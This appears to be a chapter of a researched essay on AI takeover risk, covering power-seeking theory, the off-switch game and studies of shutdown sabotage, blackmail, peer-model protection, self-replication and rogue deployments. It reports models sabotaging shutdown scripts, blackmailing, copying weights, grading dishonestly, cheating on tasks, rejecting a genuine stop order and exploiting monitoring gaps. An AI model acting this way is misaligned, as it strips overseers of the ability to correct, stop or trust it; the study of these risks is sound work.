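The third premise of the argument against takeover is that a language model has no aims of its own. Newport says that a deployed model cannot want things to happen. He may be right, though nobody has a reliable way to find out. But a system might work steadily towards a result without wanting it as a person would, and its operators would have to deal with what it did whether or not it wanted anything.

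### Behaving as if it had a goal

A desire, in the ordinary sense, is a state of mind, but an observer can check for goal-directed behaviour without knowing whether a system has desires. A system behaves as if it had a goal when it reaches the same result from different starting points and tries another way when the first is blocked. If Maria's AI travel agent finds that the early flight to Vienna is full, it may search for a connection through Frankfurt, whether or not it cares about her meeting. Describing a system as having a goal helps people predict what it will do. Someone playing chess against a computer does better by assuming it is trying to win than by reading its code.

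The most obvious source of a model's goals is the task in its prompt. An agent's scaffold sends the task again with every call, so the goal lasts as long as the run does. Some tasks, such as keeping a website running, also have no natural end, and an agent cannot do that job while it is switched off.

Training can give a model lasting habits that amount to goals. Developers reward good results, and training strengthens whatever led to them, which may not be what the developers intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model exploits flawed scoring, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the scoring may be correct but the model learns a different goal that happened to earn the same score in training. In a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, researchers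 trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

Habits of this kind can carry over to new tasks. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1 percent of trials, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it.

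A model may also take on the goals of a character. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot resembles an improvising actor more than a person with settled beliefs. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a language model need not settle on an object at the start, as a human player does. If the user asks for the answer several times, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. Similarly, a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off may be playing a character who would say that, without having any fixed wish of its own.

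This seems to support Newport, but Shanahan and his co-authors concluded that an agent can do real harm even if it is only playing a role. An actor who plays a murderer uses a fake knife, while an agent that plays a character fighting for survival may have a real email account, which it could use to deceive people.

### Why power would help with almost any goal

A machine that was not built to seek power might still seek it as a means to something else, as people seek money. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He argued that unless its designers take precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, because it can't play while it is off, and will try to get more computing power, because that would improve its play. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in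 *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which lists several instrumental goals that would help with a wide range of final goals. These instrumental goals include self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, self-improvement, better technology and more resources.

The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. The system acts to bring about some result and takes the later effects of its actions into account.
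2. For most results, it helps to stay in operation and to have more resources and abilities.
3. The system can recognise this and has some way of acting on it.
4. Nothing outweighs the advantage, such as a trained restraint or the risk that people will notice and stop the system.

Therefore the system will tend to seek these things, although nobody asked it to.

None of the premises involves desire, fear or consciousness, so the argument would apply to a system that only behaves as if it had a goal. Agents built on language models meet the first premise to some extent, since they plan over many steps. The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because more power is rarely worth the trouble for a short task with a clear end. Maria's agent, for example, finishes its job in seven calls, and taking over the airline's computers would be far too risky a way to change a booking. The argument is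 stronger for long, open-ended or competitive tasks, because extra resources would help more and a shutdown would have more time to interfere.

Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that appear unless developers counteract them. His argument is therefore about what developers have to prevent, and it does not show that they will fail to prevent it.

### A measure of power

Alexander Turner, the researcher who later warned about self-fulfilling training data, gave the second premise a mathematical form. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so they are measuring "power to" rather than power over anyone. In simplified notation:

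$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state. The reward function $R$ represents one possible goal by giving every state a number, and $R(s)$ is the number for $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much. $V^{*}(s)$ is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from $s$ onward if it always made the best choice for that goal. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over goals drawn at random from some distribution. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and receives that reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps POWER on the same scale as the rewards.

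Suppose an agent can either accept a shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three other permanent outcomes. Each outcome is independently assigned a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the final outcome counts. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, so there is a 3 in 4 chance that staying on is the better choice.

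The same draws determine the POWER values. An agent that has shut down gets a single value, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that is still on can take the highest of three values. The highest of $n$ such draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so this agent's POWER is 3/4.

The 3-in-4 result does not depend on how the values were drawn, as long as every outcome is treated the same way. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. The highest number falls on shutdown in 6 of these and on one of the other outcomes in 18. Turner and colleagues prove general theorems based on the same idea. If the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, plus others, then for most reward functions it is best to keep the larger set available. They show that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this structure.

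The theorems therefore show that a machine could prefer to stay on without having human instincts. In the small case, the preference arises because more outcomes are possible if the machine stays on than if it is switched off.

### How much the theorem proves

The agent in the theorem always makes the best possible choice for its goal, and no trained model does. Turner has since sharply criticised his own approach, calling the focus on optimal behaviour misguided. He also stresses that reward is a signal that changes a model's weights during training, not a goal that the model takes over from its developers. A model rewarded for finishing tasks has learned whatever habits finished them, but this does not mean it will plan to get more reward.

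His later work no longer assumes that the system chooses perfectly. It covers any process that can produce systems aimed at many different outcomes, including systems that settle for a good-enough result. If more of those outcomes require staying on than shutting down, most settings of the process will produce a system that stays on. This is closer to how companies train models, but it still counts the possible goals and does not predict which one a company will end up with.

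Companies do not choose goals at random. Suppose training in the small case fixes the value of shutdown at 0.9 and leaves the other three values to chance. Staying on is then better only if at least one of the three exceeds 0.9, which happens in 27 percent of draws ($1 - 0.9^3$). If training makes shutdown as good as the best possible outcome, the agent never has a reason to resist. However, people mostly give agents tasks that a switched-off agent cannot finish, which gives the agent a reason to stay on. The outcome depends on whether training reliably offsets this, which is an engineering question that cannot be answered with a theorem of this kind.

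In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are chosen at random, and used decision theory to see what would follow. He found that such an agent, if rational, is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He did not find a bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources. He thinks this supports the prediction of a catastrophe weakly at best. A defender of Bostrom could reply that a preference for more options is already a problem for operators, because an agent has no options once it is switched off. But the strength of this preference depends on the decision, and in many ordinary decisions every option leaves the agent running.

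Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also doubts that the theorems tell us much about whether AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. An agent that would choose to stay on rather than shut down is seeking power in Turner's sense, but disabling its operators would be a much larger step, which could well fail and might not help with the task. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

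The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a more cautious case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which does not assume random goals or perfect choices. He considers only systems with advanced capabilities, the ability to make and carry out plans, and enough understanding of the world to see what they would gain from power. If such a system has faulty objectives, he argues, we should expect some of its faulty behaviour to involve seeking power, unless something prevents it. He divides the route from there to disaster into steps and estimates a probability for each. Multiplying them gave him about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. The figures are guesses, but the steps show that the danger depends on several things going wrong, including people failing to correct the system in time.

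### Blackmail and shutdown tests

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether existing models behave as the argument predicts. The blackmail test, in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an executive's affair, was part of a larger experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The experiment put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at invented companies. The researchers varied whether the company's new direction conflicted with the goal in the model's prompt, and whether the company planned to replace the model. Either condition alone could produce harmful behaviour in some models, but the models almost never misbehaved when both were absent. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that some models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors despite explicit instructions not to, but that Anthropic had not seen such behaviour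 in Claude's actual use.

The comparison between conditions is the best part of the experiment because it connects the behaviour to a threatened goal or shutdown. It is less clear why the models acted this way. Uuk and colleagues point out that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way to preserve the goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. Some models reasoned about the company's interests rather than their own survival. The models could also suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

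*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced most of the earlier results on self-preservation to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. When the researchers removed this language, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing. They added that businesses hardly ever write such prompts. This is reassuring for ordinary deployments, but a careless sentence in a prompt could bring the behaviour back.

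Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a much plainer test in 2025. A model worked through simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a warning that the computer would shut down once it requested the next problem. It could accept this and leave the work unfinished, or change the script that would carry out the shutdown. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

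Critics at Google DeepMind thought the models were confused about what people wanted. The prompt included instructions to complete all the problems and to allow a shutdown that would make this impossible, but it didn't specify which took priority. When the critics added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade replied with more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, using clearer instructions. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still interfered with shutdown, and the rate was as high as 97 percent in the worst conditions. Clearer and stronger instructions usually reduced it. The models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though operators normally put their most authoritative instructions there.

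Ambiguity therefore explains much of the resistance, but apparently not all of it. The part it explains still matters to operators, because people often write ambiguous instructions. These results don't require a fear of death, since a model that has learned to finish tasks and work around obstacles may treat a shutdown script as one more obstacle.

### Protecting other models

Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found something that the instrumental argument does not obviously predict. They tested seven models in scenarios at an invented company, where the model had to evaluate another model or manage the files containing that model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The prompts neither asked the tested model to prevent this nor stressed the importance of its task. Documents in the scenario described its relationship with the other model.

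All seven models protected the other model at least some of the time. Kahn says they gave it better marks than it deserved, disabled the mechanism that would shut it down, and copied its weights to another server. Some graded dishonestly only when they thought nobody was watching. In 99.7 percent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97 percent of trials, in one case changing a file's date so that it would qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused to do the job, called it unethical, and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

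The researchers also found that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in an average of 31 percent of trials when another model was present, but in only 1 percent when there was no other model. Gemini 3 Flash wrote that if it were shut down, the other model would "lose its partner". The models even protected others that had been uncooperative, though much less often.

Saving another model does not help a model grade that model's work, so this behaviour is hard to explain as a means to the task. It looks more like something the models learned in training or a part they were playing. The researchers do not know the cause, but they suggest role-playing, imitation of patterns in human writing, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, or a real tendency to preserve other models. The setting may have encouraged role-play, because its company was called OpenBrain, the name of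 the leading AI company in AI Futures Project's takeover scenario. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also copied weights frequently when the researchers ran the scenario in software that companies use to build real agents.

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn that her team had not yet tested whether models would do the same to save a human employee from dismissal. If they did, the behaviour would look more like misplaced kindness than solidarity among machines. Either way, a company that relies on one model to check another would have a problem, because the checker might hide failures that would justify shutting the other down.

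### Power-seeking in routine work

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tried to measure how often models seek power in routine work. Tests built around a threatened shutdown can show what a model might do under pressure, but they provide little evidence about its routine behavior. The researchers had seven models work as system administrators on an isolated Linux computer, with jobs such as configuring a login service or creating a user account. They looked for models taking access the job didn't require, such as by adding their own key to an account so that they could get back in later.

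Each model did a series of ten jobs in one continuous conversation, and did the series ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 jobs across all models. In one condition, the prompt warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. In another, it warned that people would review the work for shortcuts. The third condition included both warnings, and the fourth included neither. Another language model read the records and flagged possible power-seeking.

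The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 jobs, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or about 1.4 percent of all jobs. The reviewers also checked a sample of the unflagged jobs and found nothing the judge had missed. To make sure the method could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 times with outright instructions to acquire privileges and persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs.

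| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Average score for cheating on tests | Average score for resisting a change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

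The low rates are the best evidence in this group that current models do not generally try to gain power while doing ordinary jobs. The threat of termination did not raise the overall rate. Before correction, the judge flagged 1 percent of jobs when the prompt contained only that threat and 2 percent when it contained no warning. This does not fit well with the simple idea that a model protects itself whenever it learns that someone may shut it down.

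The highest rate, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, may overstate the model's interest in power. The model could see the names of later jobs, and it often started on them without instructions, making up the requirements. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of its score to this confusion. An operator would still want to know that the model had changed settings without being asked, but fixing confusion is different from fixing an interest in power.

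When its pass rate fell below the limit, Claude Opus 4.6 often reacted to the threat by going back to repair earlier failures, and it wrote in its notes that it wanted to get above 70 percent. It did not hide this or give itself more privileges. An employee who heard the same warning might also go back to repair earlier failures, and it would be odd to call that a bid for power.

The last column of the table is more worrying for operators. In some runs, the researchers sent the model a security alert that contained a code mentioned in its original instructions and told it to abandon its work. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts, saying that an attacker must have stolen the code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and proposed a new system of signed messages. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately, so the low rates of power-seeking exclude them, although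 their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination.

The models had a reasonable excuse, because the alert arrived as an ordinary user message and an administrator should not obey every stranger who claims to represent security. But the alert was genuine, and an operator who sends an order to stop needs it to work. A refusal out of caution about attackers could leave the operator in the same position as a refusal out of self-preservation.

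Power-seeking was also more common in longer jobs. Models sought power in 8.7 percent of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 percent of those that took five or fewer. This could mean that persistent models encounter more opportunities to seek power, or only that a confused model makes more mistakes the longer it continues. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 turns per job, and they note that agents working for days or weeks might behave differently. They also told the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice, so a stricter definition would give higher rates.

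Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Rogelberg cites a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases in which a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. That is about 4 in 1,000, but the cases include much more than power-seeking, and the rate would apply to AI use in general only if the transcripts were typical.

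### What "weakly plausible" means

Uuk and colleagues carried out the most systematic review of such experiments, examining 19 studies of eight properties that writers on loss of control consider important. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. A study that failed on any of these criteria counted as "speculative". One that deserved caution on most of them counted as weak evidence for or against the property, and one that did well on most counted as strong evidence.

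| Property | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | Weakly plausible | Models complete long tasks, but in a narrow range of fields |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible | One study, which may show something else |
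| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Two studies under controlled conditions |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the conditions were artificial |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Two studies, both built around a crisis |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | Weakly implausible | The strongest study found little sign of it |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Mostly positive results, often with strong prompting |

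Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that some evidence supports it but most of that evidence has serious weaknesses. The term is not a probability estimate, so it does not mean "unlikely". They do not combine their eight verdicts into an estimate for loss of control as a whole, because nobody knows how the properties interact or whether having all of them would be enough to cause it.

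The verdicts also depend on how strictly the reviewers score the evidence. Stricter scoring makes six of the eight properties speculative and leaves only strategic deception weakly plausible, while more generous scoring makes agency and strategic deception highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues prioritised influential studies, which tend to report striking results, so their selection probably favours evidence of danger. Some evidence of danger, however, may never become strong, because no responsible researcher would let a model try to escape onto the open internet.

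The review's most important limit is that it covers only models available up to the middle of 2025. It therefore leaves out the models in the peer-preservation study, most of those in *SysAdmin*, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Some of its conclusions already look dated. Its conclusion on persuasion, for instance, relies on two studies that predate the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Uuk and colleagues expect their judgements to change as models and tests improve, and they warn regulators not to treat the review as an upper limit on the risk.

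## Whether operators could always switch it off

The fourth premise of the argument against takeover is that operators can switch the system off. Having a switch within reach is not always enough, and it did not save the crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed. The premise looks like the safest of the four only because every AI system is a program running on a machine that somebody owns.

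### What operators can cut off

| What operators hold | What they can do with it | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Delete or lock the file, so that nobody can start another copy | Copies of the file that someone has already taken |
| Chips and electricity | Stop the program or cut the power | Copies running on other people's machines |
| The network | Disconnect the system from the internet | Anything it sent out beforehand |
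| Accounts and credentials | Cancel passwords, keys and payment cards | Accounts in other names |
| The legal right to stop it | Instruct staff and suppliers, or go to court | People who ignore the order or stay anonymous |

Different parties often control the means of shutting an AI system down. A shop that runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude can cancel its own account, but only Anthropic can withdraw the weights, and the chips may belong to a cloud company. Any one of the three can stop the chatbot. An agent that has opened accounts with several other companies is harder to stop, because all of them may have to act.

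### Knowing, finding, paying and acting in time

Switching a system off works only if its operators know that something is wrong, can find every running copy, are willing to accept the losses from stopping it, and act before the damage is done.

Operators can't use an off switch to stop a break-in they don't know about, and they may not find out for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to other organisations' systems. It did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August because the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million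 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI also did not realise at once that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it likely that it could prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment it knows about, or by hidden misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It considers this only "somewhat likely" for hidden misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, though it also thinks its models are very unlikely to have this kind.

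Even one person can have difficulty finding every copy. Suppose Maria's AI travel agent has rented a server to check prices every day and has started a second agent there. Closing the program on her laptop won't stop the price checks or the second agent. She can cancel the server, but only if she knows it exists. If the agents send their requests to a commercial model, the company that runs the model can also cut them off, wherever the server is. Nobody can do this for a model with published weights, because nobody has a list of the copies.

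Operators who depend on a system may decide that they can't do without it, and AI companies also have competitors to think about. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's current safety policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including a delay to its Mythos model. Both have a point, since a company that accepts a delay of a few weeks might still refuse to stop for a year. Bengio and colleagues expect companies that deploy AI to face similar pressure to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop.

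Operators may switch an agent off too late because software acts much faster than people. An agent that takes one action a second takes 600 in the ten minutes an engineer spends finding the right person to call. If one of those actions is irreversible, switching the agent off won't undo it, and only requiring approval beforehand would have helped.

### The off-switch game

Operators can switch a system off more easily if it does not interfere. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues quote him in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) and ask when a machine would have a reason to let people do this.

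Their game has two players, a person and a robot. The robot has a plan that would be worth some amount $U$ to the person. It wants only what is good for her, but it is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative. It can carry out the plan at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. What the robot gains by waiting is:

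$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

$\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan worth $U$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the robot's beliefs about $U$. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10, and the robot estimates a 70 percent chance that it is worth 10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average ($0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10$). If the person always recognises and stops a bad plan, waiting is worth 7 on average, because a stopped plan is worth 0, so the robot gains 3 by leaving its switch alone. If its estimate were 100 percent, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, and it would gain nothing by leaving the switch alone.

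| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who is always right | Wait for a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The last column should worry operators, because they do make mistakes. In this example, the robot does better by waiting only as long as its doubt is greater than the person's error rate. At 95 percent confidence it has only 5 percent doubt, so it does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that ignoring a person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

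Developers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra doubt reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more options to choose from. Their calculations for fallible people relied on convenient assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of errors.

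The main objection is that the robot may not stay uncertain about what the person wants. It defers to her because, in the game, it can only learn what she wants from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from her order to stop and has no reason to obey. The website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The objection is serious because operators most need the switch when a system is confident and wrong.

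Differences in knowledge also cause trouble, because a robot that has seen something the person has not may expect her to stop a good plan by mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to players with incomplete information. In any case, developers do not train language models to keep an explicit estimate of what people want and how uncertain that estimate is. In the shutdown experiments, the language models' behaviour depended heavily on how researchers worded the instructions.

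### What a system would need to last without its operators

To keep running where its operators couldn't switch it off, a system would need a copy of its weights, hardware to run them on, a way to pay for the hardware, and maintenance.

Consider a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, stored at one byte each:

$$10^{12} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 1{,}000\ \text{GB} \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}000\ \text{GB}}{80\ \text{GB}} = 12.5$$

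The model's weights take up about 1 terabyte. The accelerator chips that run such models often have 80 GB of memory each, so the weights alone require at least 13 of them. The KV cache, which stores intermediate results as the model processes text, also takes up memory. Accelerators usually come eight to a machine, so a more realistic minimum is two machines, with 16 accelerators in total.

Taking the file would be the first difficulty. Sending 1 terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, and a transfer that large is conspicuous on most networks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to the weights. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of none at Meta.

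The system would then have to earn enough money to keep running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a cloud price of $5 to $8 an hour for two such accelerators. At that rate, the 16 needed for a trillion-parameter model cost roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a day. According to 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, and it made nothing in four runs. That $5,000 would have kept a trillion-parameter model running for three to five days.

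A system could avoid paying for computers by taking over other people's machines, but it would lose them whenever the owners noticed. Renting would also be difficult because cloud companies require identity checks, which Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass. Somebody also has to replace broken chips and keep the electricity on. A cloud company does this for its customers, but it can also close their accounts.

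Smaller models make almost all of this easier. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 GB at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a single accelerator that costs $1 to $2 an hour, and $5,000 would pay for more than three months. At half a byte per parameter, which reduces accuracy somewhat, it would fit on a good gaming computer. If the weights are open, nobody has to steal them, and anyone with a copy can remove the developer's safety training by training the model further. Small models have so far been less capable than the largest ones, and therefore less able to keep themselves running without help, but they are improving quickly.

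### Tests of self-replication

Early tests of self-replication looked at the steps separately or skipped the hardest one. Air and colleagues review several of these tests. In RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. In another experiment that year, a fairly small model succeeded 70 percent of the time, but it was given direct access to the machine it had to copy itself to. Britain's AI Security Institute found that success rates rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, and saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

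Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a complete copy of a model there, and get it running. They believe they were the first to test this whole sequence. Alibaba's Qwen models, which have open weights, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

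| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Its own | 13% | 13% |
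| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Its own | 33% | 27% |

Claude Opus 4.6 came only nine months after Opus 4, so the improvement was very fast. But Claude reproduced a different, weaker model, Qwen. If this happened outside a test, Anthropic could switch Claude off but could do nothing about the Qwen copy.

The copies could also copy themselves. After a single prompt and with no human help, the smallest Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company needs 10 days to detect an intruder. If every copy made one attempt an hour and a third succeeded, one copy would become about a thousand within a day, but only about four if 6 percent succeeded, which was the larger Qwen model's success rate on the third server in a chain.

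Both calculations assume an unlimited supply of easy targets, which is the experiment's largest departure from real conditions. The researchers built each server with one simple weakness, no defences, and a password where the agent could find it. They also told the agent which server to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find reachable, badly protected machines with powerful accelerator chips, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. The agents were also following instructions, so the results don't show whether they would attack servers unprompted.

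AI companies have given replication a smaller place in their safety policies. Anthropic once listed it as a capability that would trigger stricter safeguards, but downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from its capability thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up a model's release. Replication may be a poor trigger for safeguards if a model cannot survive for long afterwards, but test results have become much less reassuring since the companies began making these changes.

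### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent that works inside an AI company already has much of what an escaped agent would lack, including nearby weights and chips and electricity that the company pays for. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

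Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each company also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. According to 80,000 Hours, they could also take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for could access, and hide this from casual oversight. They were much worse at strategy and stealth. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at distinguishing effective plans for evading the company's oversight from ineffective ones.

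METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme measures to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. But agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one very hard programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. In another case, it was told to use a particular older model, but its assigned account had run out of credit, so it used a free model it found online instead. An agent that treats a limit on computing power the same way might start a rogue deployment just to get its work done.

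Agents had the opportunity because employees often let them work with the employees' own permissions, including permission to start jobs in the cloud. Outside researchers found serious gaps in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. They estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. However, a rogue agent would have to take many actions to achieve anything. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude, and he estimated that the company would catch a real one within days, or weeks at most. It could then find and undo most of the early sabotage.

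METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. By the working test, such a deployment has little power over the company unless it does something irreversible before anyone starts investigating.

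METR relied on the companies' voluntary cooperation for its evidence. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public being told, and all could remove confidential details about themselves. METR didn't need their approval for its conclusions, but it admits it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The verdict also applies only to the models of early 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year.

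Several narrower reviews have followed. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI for three weeks in July and August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, which were released to the public as a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected its working safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood has checked the fixes.

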